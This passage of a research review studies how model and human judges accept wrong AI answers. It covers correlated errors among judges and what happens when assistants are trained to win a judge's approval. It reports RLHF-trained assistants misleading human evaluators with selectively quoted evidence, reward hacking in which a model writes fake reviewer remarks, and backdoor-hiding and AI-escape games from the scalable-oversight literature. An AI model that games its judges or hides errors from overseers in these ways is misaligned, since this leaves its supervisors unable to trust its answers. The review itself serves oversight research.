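Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the judge accepted errors that matched its own, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge rejected right answers it had missed. A weak supervisor that grades this way can therefore seem too strict overall while still accepting every error it shares with the assistant.

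### A measure of overlapping mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define a measure that corrects for this, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It has three parts:

observed agreement = average over questions of the sum, over options, of p₁ × p₂

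chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × m

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to an option, and a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the right option. The last term, m, is the chance that two models that each pick a wrong option at random pick the same one, which is 1/3 with four options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree.

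If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and each answer is treated as certain, their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 × 1/3, or about 0.653. They might both be right on 70% of the questions and both wrong on 10%. If they always give the same wrong answer on that 10%, they agree on 80% of questions and CAPA is 0.42. If they always give different wrong answers, they agree on 70% and CAPA is 0.13. An older measure that records only whether each model was right would give 0.375 in both cases.

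Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. They used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to calculate how similar each judge was to each model. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accurate models tend both to resemble a good judge and to deserve high scores, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlations then ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges, and all were statistically significant.

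In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). These scores put a lower limit on false acceptance:

lowest possible false acceptance rate = (share accepted − share right) ÷ share wrong

If the models were as accurate in free text as in multiple choice, the judge accepted at least 51% of the wrong answers from a smaller model in its own family and at least 33% of those from Llama.

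Students trained on weak labels also gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap. One reason is that the supervisor has learned some things that the student hasn't. On test items that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42% of the time, so the ceiling used to calculate the recovered gap is not a true upper limit.

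The researchers also compared 130 models in groups of similar accuracy, counting only pairs from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. If that continues, judges may become less useful for checking equally advanced assistants as models improve.

### Why more judges may not help

A natural response to an unreliable judge is to combine several judgements. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) considers three independent judgements, each with a 25% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer. A majority vote accepts the answer with probability 5/32, or 16%. If one acceptance is enough, the probability rises to 37/64, or 58%.

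Majority voting only helps if each judge accepts fewer than half of the errors. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers. Three independent judges with that same rate would accept 92% of them by majority vote.

Shared errors limit the benefit even when each judge is fairly good. Suppose each judge accepts 25% of wrong answers, but 10% of wrong answers fool every judge. On the rest, each judge independently accepts one in six. The overall rate for a single judge is still 25%, yet large panels do much worse than independent ones:

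| Judges | Majority vote, independent | Majority vote, shared blind spot | All must accept, independent | All must accept, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 16.7% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| 9 | 4.9% | 10.8% | under 0.001% | 10.0% |

Adding more judges cannot bring the rate below 10%, and requiring all of them to accept an answer also means rejecting more right answers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) studies a more general version in which each wrong answer has its own probability of being accepted. It uses Zhou and colleagues' results to argue that stronger assistants produce more of the wrong answers that judges nearly always accept.

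Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap in a panel of nine models from seven companies. The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people per item. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

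All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel, though identifying the best judge requires an answer key. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

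Some items were ambiguous, so a shared "error" could be a reasonable reading that most people did not choose. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem on legal questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

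Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two judges both accept a false claim:

joint false acceptance = F₁ × F₂ + r × √(F₁ × (1 − F₁) × F₂ × (1 − F₂))

F₁ and F₂ are the two judges' false acceptance rates, and r is the correlation between their errors on false claims. With both rates at 25% and a correlation of 1/3, both judges accept 12.5% of false claims, twice the rate for independent judges. Lowering the correlation reduces only the second term.

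Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models, using simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint false acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair is more informative than knowing which companies made the models.

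### Longer tasks, newer models and human supervisors

Nearly all of these results come from questions with short answers that a program can check against a key. Judges may do worse on longer work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) asked model judges to tell AI agents' real successes from their false claims of success. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, no judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the judge the full, correct task specification did not help.

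The models in the main grid are also well behind current ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, and found the opposite tendency, toward rejecting solutions. The models wrote programs to check whether an agent had completed its task, and these programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and 4% to 21% of invalid ones. This doesn't show that newer models have become stricter judges, because writing a checking program is a different task from reading an answer. Gupta and Joshi also note that tests written by models tend to reject correct work.

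It is unclear how well any of these rates would apply to people. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the panels of models, although the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. If people also share fewer mistakes with an AI assistant than another AI does, a grid of models would overstate people's false acceptance rate. The grid could also understate that rate, because the judges in Zhou and colleagues' study wrote out their reasoning for every answer, which a person with many answers to check might not do.

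## What happens when the assistant is trained to win acceptance

A false acceptance rate measured on fixed answers shows how often one judge accepts one set of wrong answers. If a developer then rewards the assistant for being accepted, the assistant's errors change. Errors that the judge misses become more common because they earn as much reward as right answers, while those it catches earn little and become rarer. The rate can therefore rise even though the judge is as good as before.

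Simply choosing among finished answers can produce this effect. Suppose an assistant is right 25% of the time, and a judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The assistant then writes eight answers to each question and submits one that the judge accepts, if there is one. If the eight are independent, the judge accepts at least one of them 98.8% of the time. Accuracy rises from 25% to 47%, but the false acceptance rate, the share of submitted wrong answers that the judge accepts, rises from 30% to 98% even though the judge has not changed.

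A model that fails a problem once will often fail it again, so real answers to the same question are not independent, and accuracy may improve much less than this. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tried the procedure on 120 programming problems, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model both writing and judging the programs. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that worked. With 16 to choose from, the difference was 59 points, and the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

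Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure gradually and can also lead the assistant to make kinds of errors that its first answers did not contain.

### Human supervisors before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, each question was about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. An assistant based on Llama-2-7B chose an option and argued for it. In the programming task, an assistant based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a Python program, which counted as right if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

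For the reading task, the researchers trained the assistant against two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two chatbots. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

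Thirty-five readers and ten programmers then judged answers the assistant gave before and after training, on 250 questions per task. Readers had three minutes and could see the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Everyone rated their confidence that the answer was right, in steps of 25 percentage points, and any rating above 50% counted as acceptance. Nobody saw the same question twice or knew which version of the assistant had answered.

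| Task and reward | False acceptance | Wrong verdicts | Change in share of all answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar verdicts | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The assistant's accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings.

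Did people become more lenient, or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones? The published figures allow a rough answer. Write A for the share of all answers accepted and E for the share of verdicts that are wrong, with p, T and F as before. Then A = (1 − p) × T + p × F and E = (1 − p) × (1 − T) + p × F, so

A − E = (1 − p) × (2T − 1)

If the assistant's accuracy stays the same, T changes only if A − E changes. On programs, A and E both rose by about 14 points, so people accepted correct programs about as often as before. On reading, where the assistant was right about half the time, true acceptance fell by about 10 points under the first reward and rose by about 2 under the second. Since false acceptance rose in all three settings, people mostly got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

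Participants' comments and the answers themselves suggest why. Before training, the assistant's arguments for wrong answers often exposed the error, for instance by defending one option and then the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and used invented or selectively quoted evidence more convincingly. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people relied on running tests, and wrong programs sometimes passed every test a person wrote. In one case, the trained assistant's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier version's passed 58.3%, but the trained assistant's program passed the evaluator's first test and the earlier version's failed it.

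These errors were natural, and they were harder to detect than planted ones. An earlier study had used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to spot bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. That probe separated good code from bad almost perfectly, but a similar one did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' programs.

### Questions that both versions got wrong

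Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the assistant got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, the rate could rise just because training fixed errors that people usually caught. Suppose the assistant first fails on 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and people accept 20% of its errors on the easy questions and 60% on the hard ones, or 40% overall. Training then fixes 40 of the easy failures and changes nothing else. People now accept 53% of the remaining errors, because most are on hard questions. The rate has risen by 13 points although no wrong answer has become more convincing. On the 60 questions that the assistant gets wrong both times, the rate is 53% before and after training.

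The comparison is even more tightly controlled for the reading task. Each question has only two options, so two wrong answers to it must choose the same option and can differ only in the assistant's argument. Two wrong programs can contain different bugs, so some of the increase on the programming task may come from a change in the kind of bug.

The restriction also leaves out any question that the assistant got wrong only after training, so 65.1% is not the rate for all of the trained assistant's errors. It reduces the sample as well. The researchers first drew 200 questions on which the two versions were both right or both wrong, in roughly equal numbers, and then 50 on which they differed. The false acceptance rate in each setting is therefore based on about 100 questions. If one person judged each answer, the standard error of each increase is about 7 points, which is small compared with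 an increase of 24 points but less so compared with 18. The uncertainty in the programming task is probably larger, because only ten programmers took part.

The researchers found no sign of a drop in effort, which could also have raised the rate. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained assistant's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Most participants made more wrong verdicts after the assistant was trained (71% and 76% in the two reading settings, and nine of the ten programmers), so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

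The researchers then repeated the training with a true reward, which the assistant earned only for right answers, and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose this time, and false acceptance rose much less. So the increase in false acceptance depends on what the reward measures, not on reinforcement learning as such.

### The dispute over the reward

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examine what the reward measured. They read the original code and found two problems in the reading experiments. Neither reward model received the passage when it scored the assistant, so it could not check an answer against the text. The assistant received only the first 482 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, and it judged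 that they did not for 88.6% of the training items and 86.4% of the validation items.

An assistant in that position can do little except guess and then argue well for its guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the assistant gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then retrained with the full passage available to both the assistant and the reward model, using the reward from general preferences. They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B because the model had to read longer texts. They also had the assistant reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from about 49% to about 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. The pattern they were looking for, rising reward with falling accuracy, disappeared.

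A further run helps to separate the causes. Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passage again and hid it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain had come from access to the passage. But the fall in accuracy did not return, which suggests that it had depended on the older model or the prompts. This kind of intervention on a suspected cause is rare, according to Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, who argue that studies of deception and sycophancy often lack it. (Fluri is also an author of that paper.)

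The programming experiment had milder versions of the same fault. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that assistant.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had used a flawed reward deliberately. They said they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check an argument against a long text. They had not prompted the assistant to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception directly. They added that shortening inputs is common in widely used training software, and that developers with less computing power than the largest companies may still do it. Chandna and colleagues object that earlier experiments with a hidden passage gave the judge other help, such as a tool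 that verified quotations. They also say that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions hiding the passage. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them, but the paper does not discuss the consequences of omitting it.

The human verdicts are not in dispute. People with the full passage in front of them accepted 65% or 70% of the assistant's wrong answers after training, compared with 41% or 47% before, though nobody has rerun that part of the study. The claim that ordinary training on human feedback causes such an increase is now less well supported than the verdicts themselves. The reward in the reading experiments had almost no connection to correctness, so those experiments are better evidence about a supervisor who cannot check the answer at all than about one who checks it imperfectly.

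The retest also leaves some doubt, because it covered only one of the three settings and involved no human judges. It checked whether accuracy fell as reward rose, but answers can become more persuasive while accuracy stays flat, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported. The criticism applies less to the programming result, because passing two easy tests is weak but real evidence that a program is correct. However, that result also has the smallest increase and the fewest judges.

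### Training against a model judge

When the judge is a model, researchers can keep it frozen and repeat the training many times. Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer grade-school arithmetic problems and judge its own answers, then trained it toward the answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. The model's reasoning mode was off, which kept accuracy near 20% and left many errors to exploit. On 1,319 test problems, the judge's false acceptance rate rose from 65% to 91%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. True acceptance was about 96% throughout, so d′ fell from about 1.4 to 0.5.

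The judge was also the model being trained, so it could have become more lenient. Zhou tested this by having a frozen copy of the original model judge a smaller set of answers from before and after training. The copy's acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89%. Judges that played no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers, with Gemma-3-12B rising from 76% to 92% and Llama-3.1-8B from 48% to 57%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the difference between the judge's acceptance rate and the assistant's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

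With a Gemma model as both assistant and judge, false acceptance rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three of five runs, but did not rise in the other two.

The effect can also be hard to see when the assistant is usually right. Zhou's main measure was the share of answers accepted minus the share that were right, which can never exceed the share that were wrong. When the Qwen3 model could reason before answering, it was right about 84% of the time, and after training the measure was only 9 points, even though the judge was accepting 54% of the wrong answers.

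Wang trained two small assistants, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight frozen judges in 12 pairings. The problems were again grade-school arithmetic. The reward was a score based on how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No" when asked if the final answer was correct. Wang counted an answer as accepted if its score reached a threshold. For each pairing, Wang set the threshold at the score that 80% of right answers reached before training, and kept it fixed for the whole run. All the judges therefore began with the same true acceptance rate, which makes their starting false acceptance rates comparable.

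| Judge | Assistant | False acceptance before training | False acceptance, steps 101–150 | Assistant's accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 44.9% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 26.5% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 16.1% | 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 28.2% | 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 26.8% | 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 35.9% | 78% | 61% → 59% |
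| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 21.8% | 54% | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 54.7% | 99% | 61% → 47% |

The starting rate predicts the final rate only roughly. The 3B Qwen, Llama and OLMo judges all started between 26% and 29% with the 0.5B assistant, but ended anywhere from 76% to 89%. A developer who had tested these three judges on fixed answers would have had little reason to prefer one over the others.

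Wang also repeated the main comparison on 324 problems that both assistants got wrong in every sample before training. The judges were fooled about as much on these as on the full set, so a change in which problems the assistants failed does not explain the rise. Most of the accepted errors were ordinary. In a sample of 220 accepted answers that were wrong according to the answer key, 127 had the problem set up wrongly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip.

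As a control, Wang trained both assistants with a reward for right answers. After 150 steps, the 1.5B assistant had gained 5.4 points in accuracy on held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The 0.5B assistant gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. So the judge's reward was why the larger assistant's accuracy had stayed flat. The smaller assistant, which produced the rises from 26.5% to 86% and from 16.1% to 47%, might not have learned much from any reward in so short a run.

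An older experiment seems to give the opposite result. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained "consultants", models that argue alone for an assigned answer, to be more persuasive. They found no apparent relationship between the consultants' skill and the judge's accuracy. But accuracy can hide a rise in false acceptance. If half the consultants argue for the right answer, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, which stays the same when training raises true and false acceptance equally.

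### The capability gap or the judge's own skill

A developer who has measured how much damage training does with one judge and one assistant may later want to use a stronger assistant. The measurement may still apply if the damage depends on the judge's own skill, but if it depends on the gap in capability between assistant and judge, training a stronger assistant with the same judge will do more damage.

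Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a model of supervision that takes both sides' capability into account. They treat supervision as a game between a supervisor and an assistant trying to get past it, and give each side an Elo rating, the measure of playing strength used in chess. With ratings G for the supervisor and H for the assistant,

supervisor's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

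A supervisor 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. These ratings are specific to each game. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating in a game rises in a straight line with its general capability, apart from a floor for models too weak to play and a ceiling for those that play perfectly. Between the two,

G − H = constant + s₁ × supervisor's general capability − s₂ × assistant's general capability

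where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two lines.

The gap account and the judge account are both special cases of this equation. If the slopes are equal, only the difference in general capability matters. If s₂ is zero, only the supervisor's capability matters. Engels and colleagues found different slopes in different games. When two models debated in front of a judge, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In a game about hiding backdoors in code, the assistant's slope was steeper than the supervisor's. But stronger models mainly wrote more backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice.

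The researchers' estimates for a supervisor 400 points behind in general capability range from 9.4% success in a simulated AI escape to 51.7% in debate, where guessing would give 50%. These figures assume a chain of intermediate models, each supervising the next, whenever that improves the odds. They are chances of winning a game, not rates of accepting wrong answers. The researchers also prompted the models to act as adversaries but didn't train them to win.

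Wang's pairings test the two accounts under training. In most of them the judge was ahead of the assistant, so the gap account predicts that the false acceptance rate should rise no faster for the judge with the larger lead. Wang chose two comparisons in advance. In the first, the 3B judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as the 0.5B assistant, and the 7B judge had 4.9 times as many as the 1.5B assistant. Despite the 3B judge's larger lead, its false acceptance rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100% after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge. In the second comparison, the rate also rose faster for the judge with the larger lead.

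Across all 12 pairings, the final damage also correlated more strongly with the judge's skill than with the gap. Wang measured skill before training as the AUC, the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The rank correlation with damage was −0.69 for skill (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 for the gap (−0.80 to 0.34).

This still does not settle the question, mainly because the two measures are nearly the same. Wang calculated the gap as

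gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(assistant's accuracy)

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x ÷ (1 − x). With only two assistants, the second term takes only two values. The seven pairings with the 0.5B assistant fall in exactly the same order on both measures, as do the five with the 1.5B assistant. Everything that could tell the accounts apart comes from comparing one group with the other. The interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, and it is probably too narrow, since pairings that share a judge or an assistant are not independent.

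The results also provide little evidence about judges weaker than their assistants. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its assistant, and it was nearly as capable, able to solve 58.5% of the problems to the assistant's 61%. Wang compared it with a judge from a different model family, and both ended up accepting nearly every error, so the comparison could not show a difference between them.

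Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied a much larger assistant that did become more accurate than its judge. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The assistant began slightly below the judge's 67% accuracy and soon passed it. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 73% and then declined, and the judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with the truth. Unlike Wang's assistants, this one learned crude tricks, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or another reviewer.

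The judge failed faster when Kenton and colleagues stopped it from reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. This result fits both accounts, because the change lowered the judge's skill and also widened the ability gap between judge and assistant. A cleaner test would keep one judge fixed and train assistants of many sizes against it, including some much more capable than the judge.

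### Keeping the rate down during training

Zhou found that a judge accepted far fewer of the trained assistant's wrong answers if it had to write down its own answer first. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when its instructions only told it to recompute the solution and reject if unsure, but 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer before making any comparison. It could see the assistant's answer in both cases. When the training reward came from a judge that solved the problem without seeing the assistant's answer, that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

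The judge in that experiment could solve about 93% of the problems, which a weak supervisor usually can't do. A judge of this kind accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same error itself, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on the problems the assistant got wrong. For a judge that can solve 20% of those problems, the limit is 80%, which offers little protection. When Zhou applied the same rule to choosing among 16 programs, it reduced the gap between the share of programs accepted and the share that worked from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. The gap grew from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

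Combining judges in the reward helped even less. Zhou trained an assistant to satisfy judges from three model families at once. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a fourth judge, not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

Kenton and colleagues instead had the judge also hear from a critic, played by the same model and rewarded when the judge ruled against the solution. Accuracy reached 75% and stayed there, compared with 77% when the researchers rewarded right answers directly. The judge's verdicts stayed about as well correlated with the truth. The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time because the judge favored longer text. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and claimed that the assistant had misread the problem.

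## Non-experts judging expert-level answers

People without legal or medical training who judge a model's answers in those fields have a harder task than the readers in Wen and colleagues' study, who had the passage in front of them. In early results, non-experts working with an unreliable model scored well above both the model and people working alone. That looked encouraging, but we can tell little from those scores about how many of the model's errors people caught.

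### Chatting with an unreliable model

Bowman and colleagues had people answer two sets of multiple-choice questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat model. One set, MMLU, comes largely from practice exams in school, university and professional subjects. The other, QuALITY, asks about short stories, which participants had only five minutes to consult. Four people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it. They could ask the model anything, and they could clear the conversation to see whether it would repeat a claim.

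| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, choosing the best of 20 written lines of reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

The researchers hired five people for each set but excluded one from each, because that person scored far too well alone to count as a non-expert (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a real supervisor would not. This doesn't seem to have helped them much, since their accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on average between the first and second halves of their work.

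Using the model made people much more confident, often too confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the researchers combined the four participants' answers, 84 of the 100 questions reached the highest possible confidence, and 16 of those 84 answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues report that participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

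### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the transcripts of these conversations. On the exam questions, longer conversations were associated with worse answers. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when Bowman and colleagues repeated the study with a stronger model, but it did not appear on the story questions in either version.

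This fits a simple strategy, in which people give their own answer when they know it and otherwise defer to the model. Question difficulty could also explain it, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even if questioning the model helped.

The strategy can raise accuracy even if the person never checks the assistant's answers. Suppose a person faces 100 four-option questions, knows the answers to 40, and has no idea about the other 60. The assistant is right on 60% of each group, and the person accepts its answer whenever they don't know the answer themselves.

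| | Assistant alone | Person with assistant | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right on 60% of both kinds | 60% | 76% | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Improved assistant, also right on everything the person knows | 76% | 76% | 24 of 24 (100%) |

The person would score about 55% alone, guessing when necessary. With the first assistant they score 76%, which is better than either could do alone. They reject 16 wrong answers, all on questions they could have answered without help, and accept the other 24 wrong answers without examining them. The improved assistant no longer makes mistakes on questions the person can answer, so the person catches none of its errors, and the pair still scores 76%.

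Bowman and colleagues' exam results are close to what this strategy would produce. People without the model scored 57%. If they either knew an answer or guessed at random among four options, they knew about 43% of the answers. If people with the model deferred to it on the other 57% of questions, and it was right on 57% of those, they would score 43% + 57% × 57%, or about 75%, which is what they scored.

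The match is partly luck. The model was probably less accurate on the questions people didn't know, which would lower the figure, but it may have given better answers in a chat than to a single direct question, which would raise it. On the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, below the 77% that participants reached. Participants could check the model's answers to these questions, and reported asking it for quotations and then searching the story for them.

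### Cross-examining the assistant

Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment with questions that few participants could answer, to limit how much people could contribute from their own knowledge. Each of 192 people received four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants then questioned the model for as long as they liked. Their instructions included tactics that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful.

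They scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. Simply accepting the model's direct answers would have scored 75%.

An extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), gives enough detail to calculate the false and true acceptance rates. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them ended with the right answer. The other 120 sided with the wrong answer or stayed at exactly 50%, which gives a false acceptance rate of about 63%. Combined with the overall accuracy, this implies a true acceptance rate of about 82% and a d′ of about 0.6.

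Participants caught 72 errors but rejected about 100 right answers, so they ended up below the accept-everything baseline. Many of the 72 also had little to do with good judgement:

- In 20 cases, the model itself argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked.
- In 12 cases, the participant found nothing useful, made a slip when entering the answer, already knew it or looked it up elsewhere.
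- In the remaining 40, the participant drew contradictory statements out of the model, pieced together the right answer from what it revealed, or did both.

By this count, questioning exposed 40 of the 192 errors (21%). Recchia and colleagues note that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or holds a consistent false belief. The trained assistants in Wen and colleagues' study had already become more consistent when they were wrong.

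### Twenty minutes of research per question

Participants in that experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and had no outside source to check the model against. Recchia and colleagues' main experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. The researchers had written or modified the questions so that nobody could find them online word for word.

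For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each option was right. They then read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and revised their estimates. The instructions described the answers as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave a final estimate. They earned $17.50 per question, and the last 39 participants could also earn $15 for each right answer.

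As guidance, a random half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For a sentence in Lojban, for example, the guidance included looking up the exact meaning of two of the verbs.

Accuracy was 73% with the guidance and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Accepting every answer would have scored 75%. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with guidance did worse by a small but statistically significant margin (72% against 74%). This difference disappeared in the second wave, which had the bonus and clearer instructions.

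Poor guidance was part of the problem. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, the researchers asked experts which of its research questions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. On average, the experts approved 39% of them, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had labelled high priority. Every set of six contained at least one useful question, but participants couldn't tell which ones were useful, and following a poor one used up part of their 20 minutes.

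Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the same questions without seeing an AI answer. These ten averaged 73%, about the same as the main groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but the comparison suggests that GPT-4's answers may have replaced people's own research more than they added to it.

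The 74% accuracy is consistent with a false acceptance rate of 90% if people accepted 95% of the right answers, or 60% if they accepted 85%. People moved towards GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, but the odds they gave it increased by about twice as large a factor when it was right. At that ratio, someone who started at 50% confidence and rose to 75% on a wrong answer would have risen to 86% on a right one. The guidance weakened this difference, because people who received it moved as far towards wrong answers as the others did but less far towards right ones.

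### Confidence in wrong answers

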